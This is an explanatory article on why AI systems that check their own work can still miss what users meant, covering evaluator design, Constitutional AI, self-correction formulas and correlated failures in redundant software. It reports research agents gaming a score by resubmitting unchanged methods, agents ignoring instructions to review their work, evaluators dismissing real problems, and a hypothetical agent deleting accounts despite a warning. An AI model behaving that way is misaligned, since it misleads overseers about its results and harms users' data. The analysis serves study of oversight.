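# Why AI systems that check their own work can still miss what people meant

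## What does it mean for an AI system to check its own work?

Reflective development means building and training AI systems with steps in which a system evaluates its own output or conduct, and the result changes what the system does next. For example, a coding assistant might write a program, reread it for mistakes and rewrite the faulty part. On a much larger scale, a company might have a model criticise its own answers and then train the model on the improved versions. Nearly all such systems today are built on large language models, which produce text one fragment at a time. When developers connect a model to tools, it can also run commands, edit files or operate a web browser. A model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps is called an agent. Developers add self-checking because a second look can catch mistakes, but it is harder to judge how much the check's approval is worth.

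The term is a descriptive label with no settled meaning. Culture's *Reflective Development*, a page from a software project for AI agents, uses it for a way of working in which the documentation from one session becomes context for the next, and people and agents review what they made and improve the tools around them. *Reflective Computing* (2026) is about human reflection, so a reflective AI in that sense would help people examine why they accept or reject a suggestion. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a paper from the company Essential AI, is much closer to the sense above. It defines reflection as examining information, evaluating the reasoning behind it and adjusting future behaviour based on that evaluation.

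The adjustment matters as much as the evaluation. A model that adds "I have double-checked this" to an answer it would have given anyway has not reflected in this sense, and neither has one whose grade for its own work is recorded but never used. The definition concerns what a system does with a judgement, so it does not require self-awareness or an inner life.

### Generator and evaluator

The generator is whatever produces an output, and the evaluator is whatever judges it. These are roles, and a single model can fill both.

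Developers first adjust a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing. They then train it on examples of good answers. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

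A trained model can produce work or check it, depending on its prompt, which is the text it receives. A developer might ask a model for a script, making it the generator, then paste the script into a new session and ask the same model to find faults, making it the evaluator. The instructions, examples and tools may differ between the two sessions, but the model's weights are the same, and so is what it learned in training.

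The agent that produces work can be more or less separate from the agent that checks it. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* describes a set-up with hardly any separation, in which the experimenters took a model's own wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. The paper calls this self-reflection, and uses situational reflection for cases where the faulty reasoning came from another source, such as a different model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has described a system with more separation, in which one agent builds a web application and another, with its own prompt, tests and grades it. An engineer can increase the separation further by using a different model as the evaluator, or a tool that is not a model, such as a compiler. Roitman (2026), in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, calls separating the agent that produces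 from the agent that evaluates the most critical structural principle in this kind of engineering. A separate prompt only partly satisfies that principle, because a system can have blind spots, meaning kinds of error it both makes and fails to recognise, and these can survive a change of instructions.

### Intent and specification

An evaluator needs a standard to judge by. The user cares about intent, which is what they wanted done, including the conditions they left unsaid. But the evaluator usually has a specification, which is a stated stand-in for the intent, such as a prompt, a set of tests, a scoring rubric or a list of principles.

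Anthropic's account shows how many substitutes can come between what a person wants and what an evaluator checks. For web design, the engineer found "Is this design beautiful?" too hard to answer consistently, and replaced it with four criteria: overall design quality, originality, technical craft and functionality. He gave more weight to the first two because the model already did well on the others. For whole applications, there were more steps. The user typed one sentence asking for a tool for making retro video games, and a planning agent expanded it into a specification with sixteen features, spread over ten stages of work. Before each stage, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on a contract. One stage's contract had 27 criteria. This arrangement is sensible, and it made the evaluator's complaints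 specific enough to act on. But the evaluator was testing against a contract that two models had negotiated from the planning agent's specification, and the user had written only the original sentence.

A specification can also cover a model's conduct in general. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, describes the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have. An online *Glossary* of the constitution's terms has an entry for "background desiderata", the implicit standards that a response should meet although the user has not stated them and might never mention them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, likewise expects its models to fill in details on their own when they act as agents on underspecified instructions, while keeping control of real-world side effects. Both companies treat the gap between what people say and what they want as normal. Users need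 not be careless to leave things out, since an instruction that spelled out every condition would take longer to write than the task takes to do.

### Where a reflection loop can sit

A reflection loop is a cycle of producing, evaluating and revising, in which the evaluation is used in the next attempt or the next round of training. Loops differ in what the evaluation can change, and there are three main places to put one.

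**Revising one answer.** Here the evaluation changes a piece of text and leaves the model as it was. Roitman writes one step of such a loop as four equations:

*s*ₜ = context(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)
*a*ₜ = π_θ(*s*ₜ)
*o*ₜ = env(*a*ₜ)
*r*ₜ = verify(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The state *s*ₜ is everything the model is given at step *t*: the task, its earlier attempts, and any criticism of them. The model π, with weights θ, uses this state to produce an output *a*ₜ. The environment sends back an observation *o*ₜ, such as an error message, and the evaluator turns all of this into a verdict *r*ₜ. The loop stops when the verdict passes some threshold or when the budget of steps or money runs out. The weights θ have no subscript *t* because they are the same at every step. Any improvement therefore has to come through the state, as the model receives its own failures and the comments on them in the next prompt.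 In Reflexion, one version that Roitman describes, the model writes a short note after each failed attempt on what went wrong, and the note goes into the prompt for the next attempt. These notes are lost when the session ends unless somebody saves them.

In Anthropic's design loop, a generator made a web page. An evaluator then opened the live page through a browser-automation tool, navigated it, took screenshots, scored each criterion and wrote a critique, which went back to the generator. A run had five to fifteen rounds and could last four hours.

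**Producing training signals.** When the checking loop is part of training, the evaluation changes the model's parameters, θ. The best-known example is Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the principles in the constitution to critique and revise its own responses during training, so the company does not have to rely on human feedback alone. Training on the revised responses then makes the model more likely to give similar ones on its first attempt. A mistaken evaluation that recurs during training can therefore shape how the model responds to everyone who uses it, rather than spoiling a single answer.

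**Evaluating or improving other models.** A model can also judge or alter a system other than itself. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* used a second model, DeepSeek-V3, to label whether the model under study had openly acknowledged a mistake in each of a very large number of outputs. The paper gave DeepSeek-V3 a description of what counts as reflection and two to four examples, then compared its labels with those of human annotators on 120 questions from each of three benchmarks. This labeling is only measurement, but it becomes part of a feedback loop when a developer uses the labels to decide which model to keep or what to train next.

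The AutoResearch system built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Roitman also describes, has a complete loop. An agent edits the script that trains another model, runs the training for a fixed time, perhaps five minutes, and scores the new model on a validation measure. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old script and tries something else. The agent is checking its own work because it wrote the edit, but the evidence comes from the behaviour of a different model. Using a single score makes the result clear, but it also means that the score is the system's entire definition of success.

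Developers combine these forms of checking. During training, for example, an agent may revise an answer several times before another model scores the final version.

### The deleted accounts

Suppose a company administrator tells an agent to delete inactive accounts, meaning those whose last login was more than two years ago. She takes for granted that accounts under legal hold will stay. A legal hold is an order within an organisation to preserve records that may serve as evidence in a dispute, and everyone in her department knows about it, so she doesn't think to mention it. The agent writes a script that checks each account's last login and deletes the account if the date is too old. Because deletion is hard to undo, the developers have added a review step in which the same model, with a new prompt, compares the script with the instruction. The review approves the script, which then runs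 and deletes accounts the administrator wanted to keep. This could have happened in at least two ways, and a third would be possible if the review had objected.

One possibility is a *missed error*. Suppose the database stores dates with the day first and the script compares them as text. The cut-off is 7 October 2024, stored as 07/10/2024. A user who last logged in on 2 September 2026 appears as 02/09/2026, and since "02" sorts before "07", the script treats last month's login as earlier than the cut-off. This breaks the instruction as written. The evaluator had enough information to catch the error but approved the script anyway. When an evaluator approves a wrong output, it is called a false acceptance. A trial run on a few accounts with known dates would probably have exposed the error.

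Now suppose that the dates are right. The script deletes exactly the accounts whose last login was more than two years ago, but some of them belong to former employees whose records a court may want. This failure is an *incomplete specification*. The review correctly found that the script matched the instruction, but the approval was a false acceptance when judged by the intent. A more careful comparison of the same two texts would only have given the same answer with more confidence. To do better, the reviewer would have had to go beyond the comparison, for instance by asking whether any accounts are subject to preservation duties. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, the assistant should similarly reason about which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

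The remaining case is an *ignored finding*. The agent's review finds a database column marking certain accounts as on hold and warns that deleting them could destroy evidence. The script runs anyway, perhaps because the surrounding program starts it once a review exists, whatever the review contains, or because the agent considers the warning and concludes that the user did ask for deletion. An Anthropic engineer saw something similar in early versions of his evaluator, which would identify legitimate problems, decide they weren't serious, and approve the work. In both cases the system detected the problem, but the finding didn't change the outcome. The evaluator dismissed its finding during the review, whereas in the accounts case the warning was disregarded between the review and the action.

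| | Script meets the specification | Script meets the intent | Review approves | Script runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed error | no | no | yes | yes |
| Incomplete specification | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ignored finding | yes or no | no | no | yes |

These cases cover every way a single script can run against the user's intent: the review objected, it approved a script that broke the specification, or it approved one that met the specification. OpenAI's Model Spec draws a related distinction between execution errors, in which the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly, and cases in which the assistant pursues the wrong goal, for example because malicious instructions on a website misled it. That roughly matches the difference between the date error and the forgotten hold. The Model Spec's distinction doesn't cover ignored findings, because it concerns how the task itself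 goes wrong, and a finding can be ignored only after someone has added a check.

Real cases will be less tidy because one script can have several defects. If the agent's script both muddles the dates and overlooks the hold, it counts as a missed error, and an engineer who improves the reviewer until it catches the date problem may reasonably think the job is done. But the next script will get the dates right and still delete the evidence. Each time, the administrator sees the same problem, that accounts that should be there are missing. To find out which failure caused it, someone has to compare the script, the instruction and the text of the review with what she meant.

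## Why build self-checking into AI development?

In the deleted-accounts example, the review step took time and money and still approved the wrong script. But skipping it wouldn't have saved any accounts, and a review that stops even a few bad scripts may be worth the time and money. The main reason to expect a review to stop some is that recognising a good answer can take far less work than producing one.

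### When checking is easier than producing

Finding the factors of 8051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 22 failed attempts before reaching 83, but confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Many practical tasks are also easier to check than to do. A school timetable may take days to put together but only minutes to check for clashes.

Other tasks are no easier to check than to do. The obvious way to check the total of a long column of figures is to add them up again. To confirm that a program has no security holes, a reviewer has to search for them, which can take longer than writing the program. For a question of pure recall, such as the year of an obscure battle, seeing a proposed answer helps only if the checker recognizes it.

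Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the intuition into something researchers can measure, the generation-verification gap. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of a generator *f*'s answers, judged by the true standard. An evaluator *g* scores each answer, and a rule *w* turns the scores into weights, for instance by keeping every answer above some threshold and dropping the rest. The gap is the improvement that this filtering brings:

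gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* reweighted by *w* and *g*'s scores) − *J*(*f*)

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a maths problem and 40 are right. If the evaluator keeps 50 answers, 30 of them right, accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 points. An evaluator that kept 50 at random would leave accuracy at about 40%, so its gap would be near zero however confident its verdicts sounded. The first evaluator still accepted 20 wrong answers. A positive gap means that filtering helps on average, but any given approved answer may still be wrong.

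For self-checking, *f* and *g* are the same model. Song and colleagues had models from several families write 128 answers per question and then grade their own answers. On school-level maths, the smallest models gained almost nothing from this. Larger models did gain, and the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with the computing power used in pre-training, at least when the model reasoned before giving its score. When different models filled the two roles, the gap widened with a stronger evaluator but narrowed with a stronger generator, because the generator's remaining mistakes were harder to spot. A developer who improves only the generator should therefore expect the same evaluator to contribute less.

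Even when checking is easier than solving in principle, a model also may not be able to take advantage of this. Sudoku is a standard example of such a task, yet on 288 small puzzles only the largest models benefited from checking their own answers. A model with 72 billion parameters solved about 9% of the puzzles, and using its own checks to filter its answers raised that to about 26%. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that checking a grid still takes some reasoning, and that the models' training text contained much less sudoku-checking than maths-checking.

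On trivia questions the gap stayed below one point at every model size, even though the largest model answered 41% of them correctly. The researchers concluded that a model either has the fact or lacks it, so checking adds little. But in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, tested them after each pass through the training sentences, and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. Similarly, when they asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of real basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

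The two results may be compatible, because the wrong answers came from different places. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores themselves, whereas the models in the trivia experiment had to judge their own guesses, which they were presumably already likely to rate as correct. This is a conjecture, because Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether their models could improve by filtering their own answers. They also describe an *aesthetic* gap, as when readers recognise great prose that they couldn't write. Anthropic's web-design evaluator depends on a gap of this kind, and when the evaluator and a person disagree, it is hard to establish who is right.

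### Where the improvement comes from

It is puzzling that a model can improve by training on its own filtered answers, since nobody has told it anything new. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that this training makes the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce, an effect they call sharpening.

A model can fail to give an answer even when it assigns that answer a high probability. Suppose it begins its answer with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. After A, ten endings are equally likely, so each complete answer beginning with A has a probability of 0.06. After B, one ending has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. A model that always picks the most likely next fragment will start with A and never reach the complete answer to which it assigns the highest probability.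 In the worst case, finding the most probable complete answer can require an enormous search, but the model can easily calculate an answer's probability once it is written down, which is the same asymmetry as with 8051.

In symbols, a sharpened model responds to a prompt *x* with approximately

ŷ = arg max over *y* of *r*_self(*y* | *x*)

where *r*_self is a score that the original model gives to its own answer. The simplest choice is the logarithm of the answer's probability. One way to approximate the maximum is to draw *N* answers and return the one with the highest score. Developers can then fine-tune the model on these winners, so that it tends to give such answers at the first attempt, without the cost of drawing *N*. Huang and colleagues tried the sampling step with seven models on six tasks, and it often beat picking the likeliest fragment each time. With one of the models, correct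 answers to maths problems had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones, which is what the method needs.

The method also requires good answers to appear among the samples. If a model gives a right answer 5% of the time, 50 draws will include at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If it gives one only once in 10,000 times, the probability falls to about 0.5%, and the evaluator will usually have no right answer to choose. Huang and colleagues call this requirement coverage and prove that training on filtered samples depends on it. A variant based on reinforcement learning can avoid the requirement by deliberately exploring unlikely answers, but it is still guided by the model's own score. Sharpening makes the answers the model scores highest more frequent, whether or not they are correct.

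Repeating the process soon stops helping. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of different sizes. The trained models got more questions right on a single attempt. But with many attempts per question, they found a right answer to fewer questions than before training, perhaps because the evaluator had failed to recognise rare correct answers.

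### Replacing human labels with written principles

Self-checking would be attractive even without this asymmetry, because human judgement is expensive. The usual way to shape a model's behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs tens of thousands of human judgements about which of two responses is better. If a developer changes what it wants from the model, it has to collect more. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to replace the human judgements about harm with a model's judgements based on 16 written principles.

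The researchers started with a model that people had trained solely to be helpful, and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then used a fixed instruction to ask how its response was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it answered that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Next they asked it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and it advised against the plan. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of about 183,000 prompts, choosing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a fresh model on the original prompts and revised responses, without the critiques, together with ordinary helpful answers.

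The second stage used reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model chose the better one according to a principle, such as picking the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. These choices trained a preference model to score any response, and the scores became the reward. People still supplied about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, so the principles replaced human judgement only on harm.

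Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the constitutional model more harmless, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels about harm. It also almost never evaded questions, whereas the earlier models often gave stock refusals. However, the critiques may have contributed little to these results. Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model and found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally an improvement. When they skipped the critique and just asked for a rewrite, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. A large model could apparently already write the better response and only had to be told to, as the sharpening account would predict. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because critiques make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

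A more recent method, *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea while the model is answering, without changing its weights. The prompt includes the whole list of principles. After answering, the model scores its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If every score is at least 3, the user gets the answer unchanged. Otherwise, the model writes a critique and a revised answer. In one test, a user asked where to buy a gun to protect his family. The model scored its first answer 2 on considering different perspectives, then added a passage on how communities differ over gun ownership.

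The researchers chose principles that the models' makers were unlikely to have trained for, such as avoiding anthropocentrism or including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. With one set of 12, Claude Haiku 3.5 violated a principle in 47% of judgements when it was only given the list in its prompt, and in 13% after the full procedure. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the rate fell from 7.7% to 3.5%. A larger model, GPT-4.1, judged the responses. To check its judgements, Bell and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate responses, and the people agreed with GPT-4.1 about as often as they agreed with one another. This supports the judge's reading of the principles, but it doesn't show whether users would want a historical parallel in their answers.

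### From prompting to training

Two methods from 2023 made self-checking loops popular. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, one model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, has the model keep notes on its failed attempts. Neither method changes the model's weights, so a model that is poor at finding its mistakes stays poor at it.

Bell and colleagues adapted Self-Refine to their principles and compared it with Reflect. They ran both methods on GPT-4.1-Mini, using the unusual set of 12 principles and a familiar set on honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness that the model already followed well. The comparison includes how much text each method processed relative to a single answer.

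| Method | Unusual principles: cost | Unusual principles: violations | Familiar principles: cost | Familiar principles: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in the prompt only | 1× | 7.7% | 1× | 0.27% |
| Reflect | 5× | 3.5% | 3.7× | 0.20% |
| Self-Refine, one round | 9.8× | 1.8% | 28× | 0.60% |
| Self-Refine, all rounds | 28× | 1.4% | 58× | 0.53% |

On the unusual principles, one round of Self-Refine left about half as many violations as Reflect at about twice the cost, though Bell and colleagues call the violation rates comparable. Running all the rounds lowered the rate only a little further and cost more than five times as much as Reflect. On the familiar principles, Self-Refine's extra revisions were associated with slightly more violations than no revision. Differences that small could be noise, but they would also be consistent with the known risk that a model will make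 a good answer worse by rewriting it.

Training can address this by rewarding a model for useful corrections and penalising harmful ones. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model attempt each maths problem twice. When they fine-tuned it on examples of successful corrections, it learned to repeat nearly the same answer. They then used reinforcement learning in two stages. The first trained the model to improve its second attempts while keeping its first attempts close to what they had been. The second rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. Before this training, the model's second attempts were worse on average than its first. Afterwards, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The rewards depended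 on an answer key, so the model learned self-correction from outside information about which answers were correct.

An answer key is less useful for proofs, because faulty reasoning can still reach a correct conclusion. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an evaluator on proofs graded by human experts and added a check on whether the faults it reported were real. The company then trained a generator to write a proof and then assess it, rewarding both the quality of the proof and the accuracy of the assessment. This training rewards a model for admitting a flaw, and rewards it more for fixing the flaw first. DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a very hard exam for undergraduates, though this took a great deal of computation to generate and check candidate proofs.

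### Loops that do research

The most ambitious use of self-checking is to let agents do AI research, including safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that studied how to train a strong model using a weaker one as supervisor, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour for which tests already existed, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

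For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of the literature and the results so far, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

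(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that fixed two tests but made no progress on a third therefore scored zero. The scoring program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

On all ten problems, the best-scoring method also improved the model's result on a further test that the agents had never seen. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, against 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method, but the researchers couldn't see how it scored and try again. The agents could, and their figure is for the best of roughly 150 methods per problem. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake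 the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and it partly measures the value of being able to test a method and revise it.

The loop was limited by its tests, however. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods didn't carry over to other tests. The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Claude Opus 4.8, the model the agents ran on, confirmed each suspected case, so the count includes only cheating it could recognise.

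In July 2026 a team led by Princeton University tested AI agents on research that has no score to optimize. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes the team's "shadow evaluations", in which an agent takes on the central question of a good unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each of two papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. They had AI tools for reviewing their own work but ignored explicit instructions on how often to use them.

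Two papers are a small sample, and graders who have spent months on their own answer may judge a different one harshly. The contrast with the ten safety problems is still informative, because the agents had the engineering skill in both cases. Agents with a fixed set of tests could find out within an hour or so that an idea had failed, while agents in the open-ended studies had to judge for themselves whether they were making progress.

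Much of the research needed to make AI systems safe is relatively open-ended. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that it includes many tasks where people struggle to tell good work from bad, and that AI agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Developers would then release a system they wrongly believed was safe. On this argument, that could happen even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone, as long as they and the reviewers who approved their research missed the same mistakes.

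## How much is a check worth when the evaluator shares the generator's blind spots?

An evaluator's approval is worthless if it overlooks every mistake its generator makes, whereas an evaluator with entirely different blind spots would catch them all. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Software engineers worked out much of how to calculate the benefit of a check in these cases in the 1980s, when some of them hoped to make flight-control software safer by having several teams write the same program. Psychologists later reached related results by studying how people notice their own slips.

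A simpler calculation depends only on how often revisions help and how often they do damage, so it requires no theory of why an evaluator errs.

### When revision lowers accuracy

Suppose a system answers a batch of questions, reviews every answer and rewrites the ones it thinks are wrong. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at the start. A right answer survives the review with probability *k*, and a wrong answer becomes right with probability *f*. After one round, the share of right answers is

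*p*′ = *pk* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose a review keeps 95% of right answers (*k* = 0.95) and repairs 20% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.2). If 60 answers out of 100 are right, the review spoils 3 of them and repairs 8 of the other 40, which leaves 65 right. If 85 are right, it spoils about 4 and repairs only 3, so accuracy falls to just under 84%. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the better system leaves fewer mistakes to repair and more right answers to spoil.

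Further rounds move accuracy towards the level at which repairs and damage balance:

*p*\* = *f* / (1 − *k* + *f*)

In the example, this level is 0.2/0.25, or 80%. As long as *k* is larger than *f*, each round multiplies the distance from this level by *k* − *f*, which is 0.75 here. The first system rises from 60% to 65% to about 69%, and the second falls towards the same 80%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same formula for language models. They call *k* the confidence level and *f* the critique score. They estimate both from a single round and use them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predictions stayed close to the measured accuracy over five rounds. They conclude that a model correcting itself without outside feedback can't exceed *p*\*, which was not very high in their tests.

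*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses the same equation to make a more hopeful argument. Whenever a model is more likely to repair a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, *p*\* is above one half, however small both chances are. Suppose that on a hard problem a model repairs a wrong answer in 3% of rounds and spoils a right one in 1%. Then *p*\* is 75%, and a model that starts with a 10% chance of being right passes 50% after 24 rounds, so even a weak reviewer can help a lot if there is enough compute to repeat the review many times.

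The balance is much less favourable for systems that are already good. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* (2026) describes this as a base-rate effect, in which even rare damage can cancel a much higher rate of repair when most answers start out right. At 95% accuracy there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so revision has to be 19 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one just to break even. This may explain why Self-Refine did slightly worse than no revision on the familiar principles. Only 0.27% of judgements contained violations to begin with, so to break even a revision would have had to be about 370 times as likely to remove a violation as to add one.

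An obvious remedy is to revise only the doubtful answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, estimate for each question how likely the model is to be right on the first attempt, and skip the revision if that chance is above *p*\* plus a margin for errors in the estimate. But they make these estimates with small predictors trained on questions for which they already knew whether the model's answers were right.

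A perfect verifier would be better still. If the system always stops once its answer is right, *k* is 1, and accuracy after *t* rounds is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵗ(1 − *p*₀), where *p*₀ is the starting accuracy. With *f* = 0.2, a system that starts at 60% would reach 96% in ten rounds and approach 100% with more.

That prediction assumes that *f* is the same for every wrong answer. Suppose instead that, of the 40 wrong answers, the system has a 40% chance of repairing each of 20 and can never repair the other 20. The first round still repairs 8 answers, as before, but accuracy can never pass 80%, even with the perfect verifier. Yang and colleagues let the rates differ in their version of the theory for single questions, but they treat *k* and *f* as constants for a whole set of questions. Their measurements on one model supported this over a few rounds. Wang and colleagues call their version a deliberate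 simplification. If a system has blind spots, its average repair rate will fall as it repairs the mistakes it can recognise.

### Two programs and the same hard inputs

Engineers have long protected hardware by duplicating it. If each of two pumps fails on one day in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. N-version programming applies this idea to software. N teams separately write a program from the same requirements, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so running several versions helps less if the teams' mistakes cause failures on the same inputs.

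Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treated this as a question about inputs. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them whose programs would fail on input *x*. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes θ(*x*) as the difficulty of the input. A program picked at random fails on *x* with probability θ(*x*), and its overall chance of failure is the average over all inputs, E[θ]. Now pick two programs separately. On a particular input they both fail with probability θ(*x*)², so over all inputs

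P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independent failures would give. The second, the variance of θ, measures how unevenly the difficulty is spread. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

For example, suppose two programs each have a 50% chance of failing on each of the hardest fifth of inputs and never fail on the rest. Each program fails 10% of the time overall. If their failures were independent, both would fail 1% of the time, but the true figure is 0.2 × 0.5², or 5%. Once the first program has failed, the input must belong to the hardest fifth, so the second program's chance of failing is 50%. Their failures can be correlated like this even if the programmers worked separately.

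The effect can be large even when no input is very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, almost 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the chance of failure below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen. Voting can even make failure more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three fails 65% of the time, and larger groups fail even more often.

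Eckhardt and Lee assume that the programs are separate random draws from one population, that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and that the voting mechanism makes no mistakes. Salako and Strigini (2013) observe in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures* that most models of this kind rest on very restrictive assumptions, which suit versions developed in rigorous isolation.

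Applying the result to a generator and an evaluator takes one more step, because an evaluator judges an output rather than producing its own. Let the second program's failure stand for the evaluator missing a mistake on that input, and suppose that the evaluator never rejects a correct output. With a generator that is wrong 10% of the time, the example gives:

| Evaluator | Outputs approved | Share of approved outputs that are wrong |
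|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% of mistakes, independently of the input | 91% | 1.1% |
| Misses half the mistakes on the hard inputs | 95% | 5.3% |
| Misses every mistake the generator makes | 100% | 10% |

An evaluator that misses more errors approves a larger share of outputs. A developer who could see only the verdicts would therefore find the fewest problems in the system whose evaluator catches nothing.

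An evaluator may do better than this, because checking is sometimes easier than producing. Suppose it misses only 20% of mistakes on the hard inputs. False acceptances then fall to 2% of all outputs. But its chance of erring on a random input is 4%, and a developer who multiplied that by the generator's 10% would expect false acceptances of 0.4%, one-fifth of the actual rate.

Using one model in both roles breaks the assumption of separate draws, and on average this never helps and can hurt. A difficulty of 0.5 could mean that every model fails on half its attempts at a hard input, or that half the models always fail there and the other half never do. In either case, two models drawn separately will both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs. One model used twice also fails both times on a quarter of them in the first case, but on half of them in the second, averaged over models. If φ(*x*)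 is one model's chance of failing on *x*, and θ(*x*) is the average of φ(*x*) over models, then the average of φ(*x*)² is θ(*x*)² plus the variance of φ(*x*) between models. That variance can't be negative, so a double failure is at least as likely with one model used twice as with two drawn separately.

Researchers have to measure how much real models' blind spots overlap, because the algebra can't determine it. The algebra also covers only outputs judged one at a time. A system that instead picks its top-rated output from many will tend to pick ones the evaluator overrates.

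### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on how uneven difficulty is in practice. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) reports the best-known test. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for an anti-missile system from the same requirements. Each version had to pass 200 test inputs. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs, generated to match what people at Boeing considered realistic use.

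The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average chance of failure was 0.0007. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a statistical test rejected independence at the 99% level. Groups of three that took a majority vote failed on 0.00004 of inputs on average, about 17 times less often than a single program. With independent failures, the groups' failure rate would have been roughly 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015. The actual rate was more than 25 times as high.

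Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They called the programming casual and the testing inadequate, and said the problem was too small to allow much variety. They also argued that a later UCLA experiment with stricter methods had turned up very few identical faults.

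Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. All the coincident failures involved versions from both universities, and some of the programmers were 3,000 miles apart. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made errors that coincided with those of a student with none. The UCLA requirements were longer, but partly because they dictated the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

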